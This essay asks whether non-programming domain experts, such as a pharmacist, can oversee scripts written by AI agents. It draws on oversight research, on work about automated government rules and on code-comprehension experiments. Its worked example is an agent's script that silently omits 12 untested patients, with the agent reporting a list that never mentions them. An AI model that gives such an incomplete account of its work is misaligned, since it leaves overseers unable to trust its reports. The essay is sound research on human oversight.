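# Can domain experts who do not program oversee the code that AI agents write?

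## What a domain expert is asked to check when an agent's plan is a script

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over several steps by using tools. It may search files, query a database or send messages, and very often it writes and runs a program. A short program of this kind is called a script. For example, to find every contract that lapses in March, an agent may write ten lines in the programming language Python, run them once and report the result.

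The person who wanted the list may be a lawyer who knows exactly which contracts belong on it but cannot read the ten lines of code that produced it. Nobody else in the firm knows those contracts as well, so she is the natural person to check the agent's work. Pharmacists, tax officials and marketing managers are in the same position when they hand such work to an agent.

### From a request to a script

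Older coding tools completed a line of code, which the programmer accepted or rejected. According to *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), newer agents take a high-level goal, plan, modify files, run code and tests, and try again, with much less human involvement. *PyBench* (2024), a set of everyday coding tasks for testing agents, uses a simple version of this process. The model reads the request, considers the situation, writes Python and runs it. It uses the result or error message in its next attempt, and stops when it has completed the task or used up its steps (ten by default).

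An agent's script is a plan because it fixes in advance what will happen to hundreds of patients or invoices that nobody has looked at yet. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) compared several formats in which an agent can act. In two of them, the instructions allowed one tool at a time, so anybody watching would see each step in turn. In the third, the agent wrote Python, and the instructions allowed loops, which repeat a step for every record, and if-statements, which determine which records get it. This matters outside software firms too, because general-purpose agents increasingly act by writing code, whatever the task, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*.

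The person who made the request may never see the code. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) examines a setup in which a business user describes a task, the AI writes and runs code, and the user then sees only the results and an explanation of the approach. In the study, the model rewrote its code until it ran without errors.

### Knowing the work and knowing the code

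Here, a domain expert is someone who has professional knowledge of the work a script does but no training in programming. A person may have professional knowledge, programming skill, both or neither. Some pharmacists write Python, for example, while a hospital's software developer may know nothing about drug safety.

Research on the topic often uses another term, end-user programmer, for someone who writes formulas, rules or small programs to get their own work done rather than as a profession. *Bespoke Visual Assistance* (2026) cites a definition by Ko and colleagues based on the purpose of the programming rather than the person's skill, so it covers both a biologist with a computing degree who scripts her own analysis and a clerk with a spreadsheet. *Spreadsheet Guardian* (2016) gives the common description of domain experts as people without a computing background who will learn to program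 only if they see the benefit for a particular task. That description fits many of them, but *Spreadsheet Engineering* (2007) had already criticized researchers for equating end users with amateurs, because some, in management consulting for instance, are skilled programmers within a narrow range of models.

Domain experts who do not program are a large group. *AHA! Strategies for Gaining Insights into Software Design* (Shaw, 2024) cites an old estimate of 80 million people using computers at work in 2005, compared with fewer than 3 million professional programmers. The figures don't show how many of the 80 million had ever written a formula. This matters because a study of people who build spreadsheets every day is weak evidence about a pharmacist who has never built one.

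### The blood-test script

Suppose a pharmacist asks an agent for every patient on a certain drug whose blood test is overdue, the limit being 90 days. There are 200 patients on the drug, and all of them have taken it for longer than 90 days. Of these, 150 are up to date, 38 had their last test too long ago, and 12 have never had one. The agent writes a script that goes through the patients one by one and applies this line to each:

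`if p.on_drug and p.last_test and over_90_days(p.last_test): flag(p)`

`p` is one patient's record. `p.on_drug` is true if that patient takes the drug. `p.last_test` holds the date of the patient's latest blood test or, if there has never been one, Python's empty value, `None`. The function `over_90_days`, which the agent defined earlier in the script, compares a date with today's. `flag(p)` puts the patient on the list, and the two `and`s mean that this happens only if all three conditions hold.

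The middle condition, `p.last_test`, checks that there is a date at all. Python accepts almost anything as a condition, even a date, which is neither true nor false in itself. Python's official documentation lists `None`, zero and empty text among the values that count as false, and nearly everything else counts as true. Python also evaluates an `and` from left to right and stops at the first false term, as agilearn's tutorial *Boolean operators and truthiness* explains, so it never makes the comparison with 90 days for the 12.

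| Patients | Number | `p.on_drug` | `p.last_test` | `over_90_days` | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to date | 150 | true | a date, so true | false | no |
| Last test too long ago | 38 | true | a date, so true | true | yes |
| Never had a test | 12 | true | empty, so false | never runs | no |

The agent has a good reason to include the middle condition. Without it, the function would try to compare today's date with a missing test date, and the script would halt with an error at the first patient who has no test. agilearn teaches this use of `and` as a guard against errors. Perhaps the first draft crashed, the error message went back to the model, and the model added two words to prevent the crash. In that case, the crash was the only event in the process that pointed to the 12, and the pharmacist never saw it.

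She sees a list of 38 names. If she looks up each one, she will find a patient whose test is overdue. But the list should have 50 names, and nothing on it shows that 12, or 24 per cent, are missing. To find any of them, she would have to open the records of patients who are not on the list. If she drew ten records at random from the other 162, she would have only about a 55 per cent chance of including at least one of the 12.

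A programmer who reviews the line will see the condition at once and may well approve of it. The best-known warning in this area doesn't help. van Rossum (2002), in *Style guide (PEP 8) updated*, told his fellow developers to beware of writing "if x" when they mean "if x is not None"; Python's creator had just met a bug of that sort, which testing had missed because the test database was never empty. A reviewer who took his advice would change the middle condition to `p.last_test is not None`. The line would be tidier and would skip the same 12 patients. The real repair is this:

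`if p.on_drug and (p.last_test is None or over_90_days(p.last_test)): flag(p)`

To write this code, the programmer has to know that an empty test date means "overdue". Skipping people with no address is sensible in a script that emails reminders. But an empty test date might also mean that another hospital did the test. The programmer can't tell which from the code and has no particular reason to wonder.

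The pharmacist could immediately say that a patient who takes the drug and has never had the test is at least as overdue as anybody on the list. Her profession already has wording that covers such patients. *Changes in medication safety indicators in England throughout the covid-19 pandemic* (Fisher, Hopcroft and colleagues, 2023) applied 13 safety indicators from a pharmacist-led programme to the records of 56.8 million patients. One indicator identifies people who have taken methotrexate, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis and other diseases, for at least three months and have no recorded full blood count within the previous three months. This includes patients who have never had a count. "No test in the last 90 days" and "a last test more than 90 days ago" sound like the same rule, but they give different results for the 12 of the 200 patients who have never been tested.

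Gaps in monitoring are common enough for this to matter. *Thyroid Monitoring and Amiodarone-Induced Thyroid Disease in Australian General Practice* (van der Meer, Leong and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,306 patients who had started long-term amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug that can damage the thyroid. Guidelines recommend a thyroid test every six months, but 226 of the patients (17.3 per cent) had none on record in 18 months. The study included only patients who had a normal thyroid test in the year before they started the drug, so it does not show how many patients have no test at all.

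Rules that people configured by hand have also failed silently. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* describes an alert that should have warned clinicians when a patient was receiving two anticoagulants. Somebody had set it to ignore duplicate drugs given by different routes. That setting makes sense for a medicated shampoo and a tablet, but it also stopped the alert for patients on both an oral and an injectable anticoagulant. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a legal analysis of clinical decision support systems, quotes a 2016 study that found existing testing, monitoring and feedback inadequate to catch malfunctions before they reach users.

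### What a description of the script can reveal

The missing 12 are a silent defect, meaning that no error message, failed test or other warning reveals them. It is less clear whether the fault is in the method or only in the code. Virk and Liu call an error in the method the script follows an approach flaw. A full description of the method would reveal it, at least in principle. They call an error only in how the code carries out the method an implementation flaw, which a description of the method will not show. In their example, the model called a function that does not exist, which no reader of the explanation could have known. In the blood-test script, a function that misread 3 April as 4 March would be an implementation flaw.

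Skipping patients with no test on record is an approach flaw, even though it came from a coding habit and looks like a technicality, because a full description of the method would have to include what happens to those patients. The pharmacist may therefore never need to read Python. She could work from a rendering, meaning any form of the script other than its code, such as a prose explanation, a diagram or a set of worked cases. A rendering is faithful if it neither omits nor misstates anything that changes what the script does.

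"Lists all patients whose blood test is overdue" misdescribes the script. "Lists patients on the drug whose last test was more than 90 days ago" is accurate, but a busy reader could still miss that the list leaves out patients who have never been tested. Virk and Liu found that marketing and sales staff flagged explicit errors in such explanations more often than missing elements. Adding more detail may not help. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026), a paper on a visual tool for programmers, argues that oversight depends less on exposing more information than on making the relevant part accessible at the right time. In this example, the relevant part is the condition that a patient has been tested before, which is one of three conditions in the script.

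### Before, during and after the run

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers about how they keep coding agents under control. Twelve of them worked at the researchers' own company. The interviewer asked about the time before, during and after a run, so the order of the answers partly reflects the questions. That order is still useful for seeing where the pharmacist might have caught the mistake.

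Before a run, the developers set standing limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, and they drafted plans with the agent or cut the task into small pieces. This is the stage at which the pharmacist could most easily step in. Had she written "include anyone with no test on record", the 12 would be on the list. But she has no reason to write down what everyone in her profession takes for granted, and one developer in the study remarked that agents often miss what is obvious to people. The agent might also show her its plan for approval, but if the plan just rewords her request, she will approve it.

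The expert can do little while the script runs. Even the developers rarely watched their agents work, and most looked at the agent's reasoning only when something prompted them. A script that goes through 200 records finishes almost at once, and the code the agent wrote has already determined the outcome. A pause before the script acts matters much more when it sends letters or changes prescriptions than when it prints a list.

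The developers talked most about checking the work afterwards. They went through the changed code file by file, ran tests, or had a second model judge the work. The pharmacist has only the list and whatever account the agent gives of it. Wang and colleagues measure how verifiable an agent's work is by how often users judge it correctly. On that measure, her careful check of 38 names scores zero, because she concludes that the list is right when it is wrong. They propose that agents provide a short summary of their key steps, including how they dealt with missing values. In the pharmacist's case, it would be enough for the summary to include the line "Twelve patients have no test on record and are not on this list."

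Unlike the domain expert, a programmer can also read the code at each of these points. Programmers do this less than one might expect, though they can still open the file when something looks odd. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) notes that line-by-line review is often treated as the main form of human oversight, while experienced developers rely on prompts, plan approval and validation. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) analyses posts by one practitioner who watches the agent's output stream by and leaves most of the code unread. Of the 21 experienced users who answered a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones, and 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review.

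### From noticing to changing

Even if the pharmacist notices that a script is wrong, she must also be able to make her objection understood and get the script changed or stopped. Together, these three abilities may be called oversight power. The idea draws on Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024). *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* examines what effective oversight of high-risk systems would have to mean under the European Union's AI Act. It concludes that an overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and what would avert it), self-control, and fitting intentions. An "approve" button beneath an unreadable script gives the pharmacist causal power without epistemic access. The necessary knowledge is divided between the pharmacist, who knows what an empty date means, and the programmer, who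 knows what the line of code does with it.

Sterz and colleagues do not list being understood as a separate condition of oversight, but it becomes one when the expert who sees a fault cannot repair it herself. If the script is a one-off, she can tell the agent, which will rewrite it, and then check the new script. The developers who spoke to Dhanorkar and colleagues felt they had to review everything again after each fix, because the agent might have changed other places too. If the faulty line has become part of the hospital's software, she must convince a programmer that the code is wrong even though it runs without errors and follows good practice.

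How much of this a pharmacist can do is an empirical question. Experiments with untrained readers test whether people like her can read the line at all. If she can't, does another form of the script show her the 12, or does it only make her surer of the 38? Once she has seen the 12, can she get the line changed herself, through the agent, or can only the programmers do it? One theory holds that writing rules as code shifts the power to decide to programmers.

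## The argument that rules written as code shift power to programmers

Public agencies faced a version of the pharmacist's problem decades before AI agents existed, when they moved their rules on benefits, taxes and fines into software. Much of the debate about that change concerns discretion, the freedom an official or professional has to decide how a rule applies to a case. Bovens and Zouridis (2002) argued in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* that software takes discretion from the officials who handle cases and gives it to the people who design the system.

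### Two Dutch agencies

Their article describes three stages. "Street-level" is Michael Lipsky's term for public employees who deal with citizens directly and have substantial discretion.

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| What computers do | store data | assess cases, with an official at the screen | run the whole process |
| Human involvement in single cases | full | partial | none |
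| Backbone of the organization | case managers | production managers | system designers |
| Officials' discretion | ample | little | none |

The Dutch student grants department went through all three. At first, officials decided whether an applicant was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant, and how much to pay. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they gave one girl less than a boy would have got because she could sew her own clothes. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s to store data and print decisions, but each automated step needed standardized input from the step before it, so officials had to fit more and more of their judgement into fixed categories. By the early 1980s they did little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in forms, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected.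 Later the students entered the data themselves.

Traffic fines changed faster. Until 1990 a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Then cameras and a central collection agency took over, with fixed fines. A missing sign no longer affects the fine, because the law doesn't allow for it and the agency has no way to consider it.

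Bovens and Zouridis say that designers make policy when they define vague terms and decide how to link one process to another. In their example, the system's algorithm applied an interpretation of the rules on students' travel expenses that an administrative court later rejected.

The article draws on the histories of only two agencies in one country, and it doesn't trace who in either agency made which choice. It covers only large agencies that decide thousands of routine cases under detailed law, and leaves open whether nursing, teaching or policing would change in the same way. A rule about overdue blood tests has the if-then form that the article describes as easiest to automate, but hospital work differs from processing fines.

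### Colorado's 900 wrong rules

The American version of the argument is harsher. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) argues that programmers routinely change the substance of rules when they translate them into code, because programming languages have a smaller vocabulary than human ones, programmers seldom know the policy, and yes-or-no questions are easier to code. It gives the example of food stamps, which help people on low incomes in the US buy food. Unemployed adults without children could get them for only three months, with six exceptions that referred to other exceptions, which referred to still others. A programmer might code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions.

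Her main evidence comes from Colorado's benefits system. Between September 2004 and April 2007, state programmers wrote more than 900 incorrect rules into it, which were applied by an engine that a contractor, EDS, had built. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that were not in any law. The count of 900 comes from the state's notes about corrections, so it includes only errors that somebody found. The error rate for food stamp decisions rose from about 2.9 per cent before the system's launch to 7.4 per cent a year after it, when the national rate was 5.5 per cent.

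Citron concludes that programmers receive vast discretion over policy that nobody can effectively review. But the Colorado code contradicted existing law, whereas the designers in the Dutch travel expenses case had to choose an interpretation. A programmer who misreads a rule can harm thousands of people, but it's odd to call this discretion if he doesn't know he has misread it. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) attributes the wrong rules in benefits systems mostly to mistakes or inattention.

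The 12 patients missing from the pharmacist's list fit both descriptions, because her request left a gap that had to be filled, and she would call the result a plain mistake.

### The argument in four premises

Neither article sets its argument out in steps, but both rely on something like this:

1. A policy or instruction leaves some choices open.
2. Code has to close them.
3. Whoever writes the code closes them.
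4. The people who could object cannot read the code.

If all four are true, the power to settle those choices passes to whoever writes the code.

Policies leave choices open (premise 1), though some leave far fewer than others. The Dutch law of 1986 described the assessment of student grants in such detail that parliament had made many of the choices itself. Whether a choice counts as open also depends on the reader, as with the word "overdue" in the blood-test request.

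Premise 2 is too strong. A script does something with every record, even if it only skips it, but it can also pass the case to a person. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers made 77 per cent of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014. Officials made the rest, either because the system had flagged a possible fraud risk or because the case had international aspects and the database lacked the data. The blood-test script could have printed the 12 on a second list headed "no test on record". So code must either settle a choice or refer it to somebody, and someone has to choose which cases to refer.

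The weakest premise is premise 3, that whoever writes the code settles the choices. Bovens and Zouridis themselves name legal policy staff alongside system designers and IT experts as the new holders of discretion. They also think that an agency reaches the last stage only if legal experts and system designers form a dominant coalition and managers who want efficiency back them. Citron allows that low-level officials may have changed a rule in practice before anybody coded it. She also cites an account from Massachusetts in which IT specialists, before anyone had written any code, talked the agency out of benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate. Studying an agency's history can't separate these influences. A better test would be to have several people independently translate the same law into software and then compare the results.

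On premise 4, Citron notes that agencies had not published the code of systems like Colorado's. A systems analyst told her that even published code would have been slow and expensive to decipher. Zouridis and colleagues describe two agencies, which handle child benefit and income tax, where even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the process. This last finding supports the premise but weakens the conclusion that power shifts to programmers, since programmers have little power over rules they can't find.

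People can also object to code without reading it. A Colorado newspaper reported the problem with the cancer patients in May 2005, but the state did not correct the rule until March 2007. In terms of oversight power, people had noticed the fault and made themselves understood, but for almost two years they could not get the code changed. The 12 untested patients are in a worse position because they hear nothing, whereas a cancer patient who loses her insurance knows that something has happened to her.

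### Is an explicit rule easier to contest?

One objection is that writing a rule as code can make it easier to challenge. The official who gave the girl a smaller grant was following an informal custom, and it is hard to appeal against a rule that nobody has written down. If that custom were written as code, it would be a line that reduces the grant for female applicants. Anyone who could read code could point to the line, and a court could strike it out for every student at once. Citron herself observes that once programmers have corrected a fault, all later cases benefit at almost no extra cost.

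There is some evidence that automated rules also produce better decisions. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in comparable agencies which found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and officials relied on it too heavily, which is a reason to doubt that a person will catch what a script leaves out.

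The objection is a good one, but it holds only if the people affected can see and understand the rule. The blood-test line is explicit, but only people who read Python can understand it. Bovens and Zouridis want agencies to put their decision trees and checklists online so that citizens can check them. A published decision tree helps only if it accurately shows what the program does and people can follow it.

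### Discretion in other places

A different objection is that the argument is wrong about where power lies. In *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020) expect discretion to gather wherever people remain uncertain about how an algorithm operates. They take the idea from the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied the factories of a French state monopoly. The factories had rules for almost everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, and this gave them power that didn't appear in the rules.

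They apply it to three cases from other people's research:

- In US criminal courts, judges could ignore or criticize software that predicted reoffending, because legal tradition had not settled what its scores meant as evidence.
- In Los Angeles, an algorithm ranked homeless people for housing, but the staff who recorded the survey answers interpreted them in different ways and so influenced the ranking.
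- On crowdwork platforms, where people do small online tasks for pay, workers used informal channels to find out what the automated quality checks would accept.

Pääkkönen and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their theory, so the cases can't show how often discretion moves this way. Colorado fits the pattern, though, because eligibility workers there entered fictitious data to work around the system's errors. In the pharmacist's hospital, the clerk who decides whether a test done elsewhere goes into the `last_test` field may affect the list as much as the line of code does.

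de Boer and Raaphorst (2021), in *Automation and discretion*, tested whether officials feel that they lose discretion. They surveyed 549 Dutch food and product safety inspectors, 82 of whom used a system that generated verdicts automatically. These 82 felt slightly less free (a standardized effect of −0.086, p = 0.069), a difference that counts as significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level. The measure was a single question about whether the agency's intervention policy felt like a harness, so the inspectors were judging the policy rather than the software. They could also depart from a verdict with a supervisor's permission. At best this is weak support for the claim that officials lose discretion, and it has no bearing on whether programmers gain it.

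In a later chapter with van Eck, Bovens and Zouridis revise their thesis. They still hold that discretion has moved to IT developers, but add that it has also moved to data analysts, who look for patterns in an agency's records and suggest whom to investigate. At the agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of developers works in a separate building and proposes changes to the software. The group has no formal authority, but in practice it steers much of the development. Officials in complex areas of law, however, still have some control over what they enter into the system, and ministers and senior managers formally control everything. Evidence on who actually decides was still thin eighteen years after the original article, and they call for more research on how engineers, data scientists and managers deal with one another.

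### When an agent writes the script

Zouridis and colleagues predict in passing that AI will replace software engineers and data analysts too, but they don't say who would then hold the discretion. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues mention a US state agency that claims its AI system "taught itself" all the state's eligibility rules. These works cover systems that public agencies run, not a script that an agent writes for one expert, so the rest of the argument here is analysis rather than a finding.

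When an agent writes the code, policies and requests still leave choices open, the code still has to settle them or refer them to someone, and the pharmacist still can't read it. Premise 3 changes, because the agent, not a person, wrote the line that skips the 12. An agent holds no office, and nobody can hold it to account. The power to settle such choices could pass to any of four holders, and the holder could vary from choice to choice within the same script.

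Programmers who review scripts are most likely to gain power where a hospital lets no script run without a programmer's approval. Evidence of this would be that reviewers often change which patients a script selects, as well as how the code is written, and that pharmacists' objections take effect only once a reviewer agrees. A record of changes and refusals would show both. If reviewers approve most scripts after a glance, they have a veto but rarely use it.

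**The company that supplies the agent.** Government software offers a precedent. Citron reports that 38 US states had hired contractors to build and oversee their Medicaid systems, and 20 of them had chosen EDS, so one supplier's mistake can appear in several states. A legal complaint on Upturn's website (2024) alleges that Deloitte knew of accuracy problems with its eligibility systems in other states and failed to take meaningful steps against the same harms in Texas.

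A researcher could give the same request many times to agents from different suppliers. Suppose one supplier's agent nearly always skipped untested patients and another's nearly always listed them, and an update reversed this behavior in every hospital at once. That would be strong evidence that the choice lies with the supplier, even if nobody there had thought about blood tests. Customers can try to take this power back. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) describes how Colorado, whose contract for its benefits system ends in June 2027, decided to move from vendor-driven development to development led by state agencies.

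AI agents may shift power from programmers to the expert who gives the instruction. An agent can rewrite the script as soon as the pharmacist asks, whereas Colorado's cancer patients waited almost two years for a correction. If experts do hold this power, their scripts should differ when their instructions differ. They should also be able to find the choices an agent has made, reverse them without a programmer, and end up with a script that does what they meant. Finding the choices is the hard part. Even if the agent does everything she asks, an expert who never hears about its 12 choices controls only the part of the task she thought of.

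It may be that nobody decides how the script treats untested patients. The same agent might treat them differently from one run to the next without anyone noticing. To test for this, a researcher could ask the pharmacist, the reviewer and the supplier what the script does with a patient who has no test on record, before any of them looks at the code again. If none of them knows, and the hospital uses the list anyway, nobody has decided what happens to these patients. Colorado's accidental rules were a similar case, but a person had written each of them, and an investigator could ask that person why.

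## Experiments on how untrained readers understand scripts

Experimenters have mostly tested students, smart-home device owners and spreadsheet users, so we can only infer from these groups whether the pharmacist could catch the fault by reading the script herself.

Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed experiment, reported in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*. They recruited 32 students at Northeastern University in Boston who had completed one introductory course taught in Python and no other computing course, so the participants had more programming training than domain experts who do not program.

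### Thirty-two students after one course

Each student did five tasks. In each one, the student first read a short description of what a function (a named piece of code that takes an input and returns a result) should do, along with one example. The student typed what the function should return for each of three inputs. The student then read a function written by Code Llama, a language model for code, and typed what it would actually return for the same inputs, or "ERROR" if it would crash. At the end, the student saw the right answers and wrote a few lines about what had happened. Half of the functions were faulty, and the researchers reminded the students that the code might contain bugs.

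One problem asked for a function that reverses each word in a list and then sorts the list. Given "cat" and "dog", it should return "god" and "tac". A faulty version reversed the words again after sorting them, so it would return "dog" and "cat". A student who understood both the problem and the code would give "god" and "tac" as the intended result and "dog" and "cat" as the actual one.

Success meant getting all three predictions right. The 32 students did five tasks each, which makes 160 task instances:

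| | Code predicted correctly | Code predicted wrongly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description understood | 40 | 55 | 95 |
| Description misunderstood | 12 | 53 | 65 |
| Total | 52 | 108 | 160 |

The success rate for code was therefore 52 out of 160, or 32.5 per cent, against 59 per cent for the descriptions. Both rates are higher if predictions are counted singly. Judging by the averages that Zi and colleagues list for different groups of students, about 45 per cent of the predictions about code and about 81 per cent of those about descriptions were right.

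The figure of 32.5 per cent can't be read as the share of functions the students understood, and it may overstate their understanding. A student who understood the descriptions as often as the group did, but never looked at the code and gave the same answers twice, would have scored almost as high. This student would pass whenever they understood the description and the function was correct, which is about 59 per cent of half the tasks, or 30 per cent. The real students were not all copying, since some correctly predicted what faulty code would do and others got correct code wrong.

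### Trust, syntax and English

The students did much better on correct code than on faulty code, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). Of the 32 students, 29 at least once gave the same answer for the code as for its description, even though the code did something different. Zi and colleagues attribute this to automation bias, the tendency to believe that a machine's output is right. Only three students said they had assumed the code would work as described.

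Students may instead have copied answers from the description because they were guessing. The web page would not let them continue without typing a valid answer, and for a student who couldn't work out what a line does, the answer already worked out from the description was the best guess available. Trusting the description and guessing would produce the same answers. The students also rated their confidence in each set of predictions, and comparing those ratings for copied answers might help to tell the two apart, since a student who is guessing ought to feel less sure.

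Unfamiliar syntax was the most common complaint. Eighteen students mentioned features of Python they didn't know, 13 mentioned built-in functions, and seven had trouble with basic ideas of programming. One didn't understand `word[::-1]`, which reverses a word, and wrote, "I have never seen two colons used like that before." Another thought a function that called itself, a standard technique, was a mistake and predicted an error for every input. So unfamiliar code can also lead a reader to reject a script that works.

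Zi and colleagues had also expected it to matter how complex the code was and whether it contained comments, which are notes in plain English that Python ignores. They found no significant effect of either, though they say the sample may have been too small to show one. The result on complexity is also weak because they define complex code as code with loops or similar repetition, yet their printed example of a non-complex function contains a loop. The faulty word-reversing function includes the comment "reverse the words again", so a reader who knew what the function was for could have caught the fault without knowing any Python.

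Students' language background made a difference only to their predictions about descriptions. The seven who had grown up without English got 68 per cent of these right, compared with 82 per cent for those raised with English and another language and 88 per cent for those raised with English alone. The groups did not differ significantly on the code itself. Seven is a small sample, but the result makes sense because symbols such as two colons are equally unfamiliar in any language. English prose used in place of code may therefore be harder for some experts to understand than for others.

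### What this implies for someone with no course at all

A reader with no training would probably do worse at predicting what such code returns. More than half of the group had trouble with syntax after a semester of Python, and more of the syntax would be new to someone who had never studied it. This is an extrapolation, since Zi and colleagues tested nobody without training, and it may not hold for the pharmacist, who differs from their students in ways that could help her.

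A domain expert knows what her script is for, but the students were solving invented puzzles about lists and words, and they misunderstood the puzzle itself in four tasks out of ten. It is fairer to compare her with the students on the 95 tasks whose descriptions they understood. They predicted the code correctly in 42 per cent of those tasks. This comparison is still rough, because abler students may account for a disproportionate share of them.

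The domain expert's task is also easier than the students' in one respect, because she can object to a script once she sees that it is wrong, without predicting exactly what it will produce. Sixteen of the students reported recognizing some piece of code as wrong without being able to predict its output, and ten of them could point to the place where the code departed from the description. The scoring gave them no credit for recognizing errors, although oversight requires that skill.

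Finally, a line such as the one in the blood-test script looks far more like English than `word[::-1]` does, so she could probably follow most of the line. But she might then believe that she had followed all of it.

### "And", "or" and "not"

Even when code uses only everyday words, they may not have their everyday meanings. A pharmacist who asks for "the patients on methotrexate and amiodarone" may well want everybody who takes either drug, but a Python condition that joins the two with `and` selects only the patients who take both. If she asks for the patients "not on methotrexate or amiodarone", meaning those who take neither, the same word order in Python gives `not on_methotrexate or on_amiodarone`. This would include a patient who takes only amiodarone, because `not` applies just to the first drug.

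Some of these words are harder than others. Miller (1974) gave non-programmers commands in natural English and asked them to arrange the commands into programs that sorted names according to the letters in them. The participants did worse when the sorting rule contained an "or" than when it contained an "and", and worse when a test was negative (the name does *not* contain a certain letter). Since the commands were in English, symbols like the double colon can't explain the difficulty.

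These people were writing programs, and reading someone else's "or" may be easier than writing one. The faulty version of the blood-test line joins three positive conditions with "and", which is the easy kind of rule, while the repaired version adds an "or". If reading follows the same pattern as writing, the pharmacist would find the faulty version easier to follow than the repaired one.

Pane and Myers (2000) believed that programming languages force people to express their solutions unnaturally, and they looked for a better notation. In one study, they examined the trouble people have with Boolean expressions, which are conditions built from "and", "or" and "not", and found that a table layout worked significantly better. Part of the difficulty therefore lies in the notation, which a designer can change, and people who fail with the usual notation may still be capable of the underlying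 logic. However, the study tested how people specify a search, and someone who is good at filling in a table may still fail to notice that a row is missing from a table someone else filled in.

### Rules for lights and locks

Trigger-action programming seems to be one of the easiest kinds of programming. The user writes rules of the form "if this happens, do that", typically for online services or home devices such as lights and locks. This form comes naturally to people. *Language and Temporal Aspects* (2023), a study of how people interpret such rules, cites earlier research in which most of the statements that non-experts came up with on their own in a programming task began with "if" or "while".

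People still misread the rules, often because they misunderstand the timing. Huang and Cakmak, in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming*, distinguish events, which happen at a moment, from states, which last. For example, a rule might say "if it is raining and nobody is home, close the windows". Suppose it starts to rain while one person is home, and that person leaves ten minutes later. If the rule is triggered only when rain starts, the windows stay open, because somebody was home at that moment. If it is triggered whenever both states hold, the windows close. The wording fits both versions, and a reader who doesn't program has no reason to suspect there are two.

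The main experiment on faulty rules is *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019). The researchers identified ten classes of bug involving timing, the order of events, and users' mistaken expectations. They showed 153 people online ready-made rules, half of which contained a bug, and asked them to predict what would happen. For most of the ten classes, people predicted the behavior less accurately when the bug was present.

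This matches what Zi and colleagues found with Python, although the readers and the notation were quite different. The pattern is a problem for oversight, because a reader who understands correct rules but misunderstands faulty ones will approve both. The cause is less clear. People may assume that a rule does what its author meant, or faulty rules may be harder to follow.

Success also varies enormously between scenarios. McCall, Zeng and colleagues surveyed 447 people for *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming*, asking them to write policies (statements of what a home should or shouldn't do), spot undesirable patterns in rules, and correct errors. In some scenarios over 90 per cent of participants wrote an appropriate policy, and in others nobody did. An average over these scenarios would depend mostly on which ones the researchers had picked, and the same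 caution applies to the 32.5 per cent reported by Zi and colleagues.

McCall and colleagues also found that people did not always object to the patterns that the analysis tools flag as undesirable. Residents may have misunderstood the patterns, or they may know something about their home that the tools' designers don't. The same uncertainty would arise if a pharmacist accepted a rule that a programmer thought was wrong.

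### Accountants and spreadsheets

Spreadsheets allow a more direct comparison between knowledge of the work and knowledge of the tool, because many people know one much better than the other. *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance* (Galletta, Abraham and colleagues, 1993) compared expertise in accounting with experience of spreadsheets. It distinguished accounting errors from "device errors", which concern the use of the spreadsheet itself. Counting a loan as income would be an accounting error, while misplacing a parenthesis in a formula would be a device error.

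The two kinds of error correspond roughly to approach flaws and implementation flaws. One would expect accountants to be better at finding the former and experienced spreadsheet users at finding the latter. An accountant who has hardly used a spreadsheet is the more useful test, because she is in much the same position as the pharmacist. If knowledge of the work is enough, she should find accounting errors about as often as a colleague who uses spreadsheets every day. If a reader first has to understand the tool, she should miss many of them, because an accounting error in a spreadsheet is still written as a formula. Her professional knowledge would then help her little until she had learned some of the notation.

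Even a clear win for such accountants would not show that the same holds for scripts. A spreadsheet shows its intermediate results in labelled cells, so an accountant can check a subtotal against her own without reading any formulas. A script normally shows intermediate results only if someone has programmed it to. The most useful follow-up would give pharmacists and programmers the same scripts, some with approach flaws and some with implementation flaws, and count how many of each kind each group finds.

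Later comparisons separate the two kinds of knowledge less clearly. *Expert and Novice End-User Spreadsheet Debugging* compared how professionals and students debugged an experimental spreadsheet. Professionals are likely to know more than students about both business and spreadsheets, so a difference between the groups would not show which kind of knowledge had helped.

Galletta also tested, with other colleagues, whether seeing the code helps people find errors. In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues, 1996), 113 MBA students searched for eight errors. Some could refer to the formulas, and others had only the final numbers. The students with formulas did no better. Those who worked on paper found more errors than those who worked on screen, but took longer. A printed format that the researchers designed did not help students find errors, but it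 seemed to reduce the number of correct items they wrongly marked as errors.

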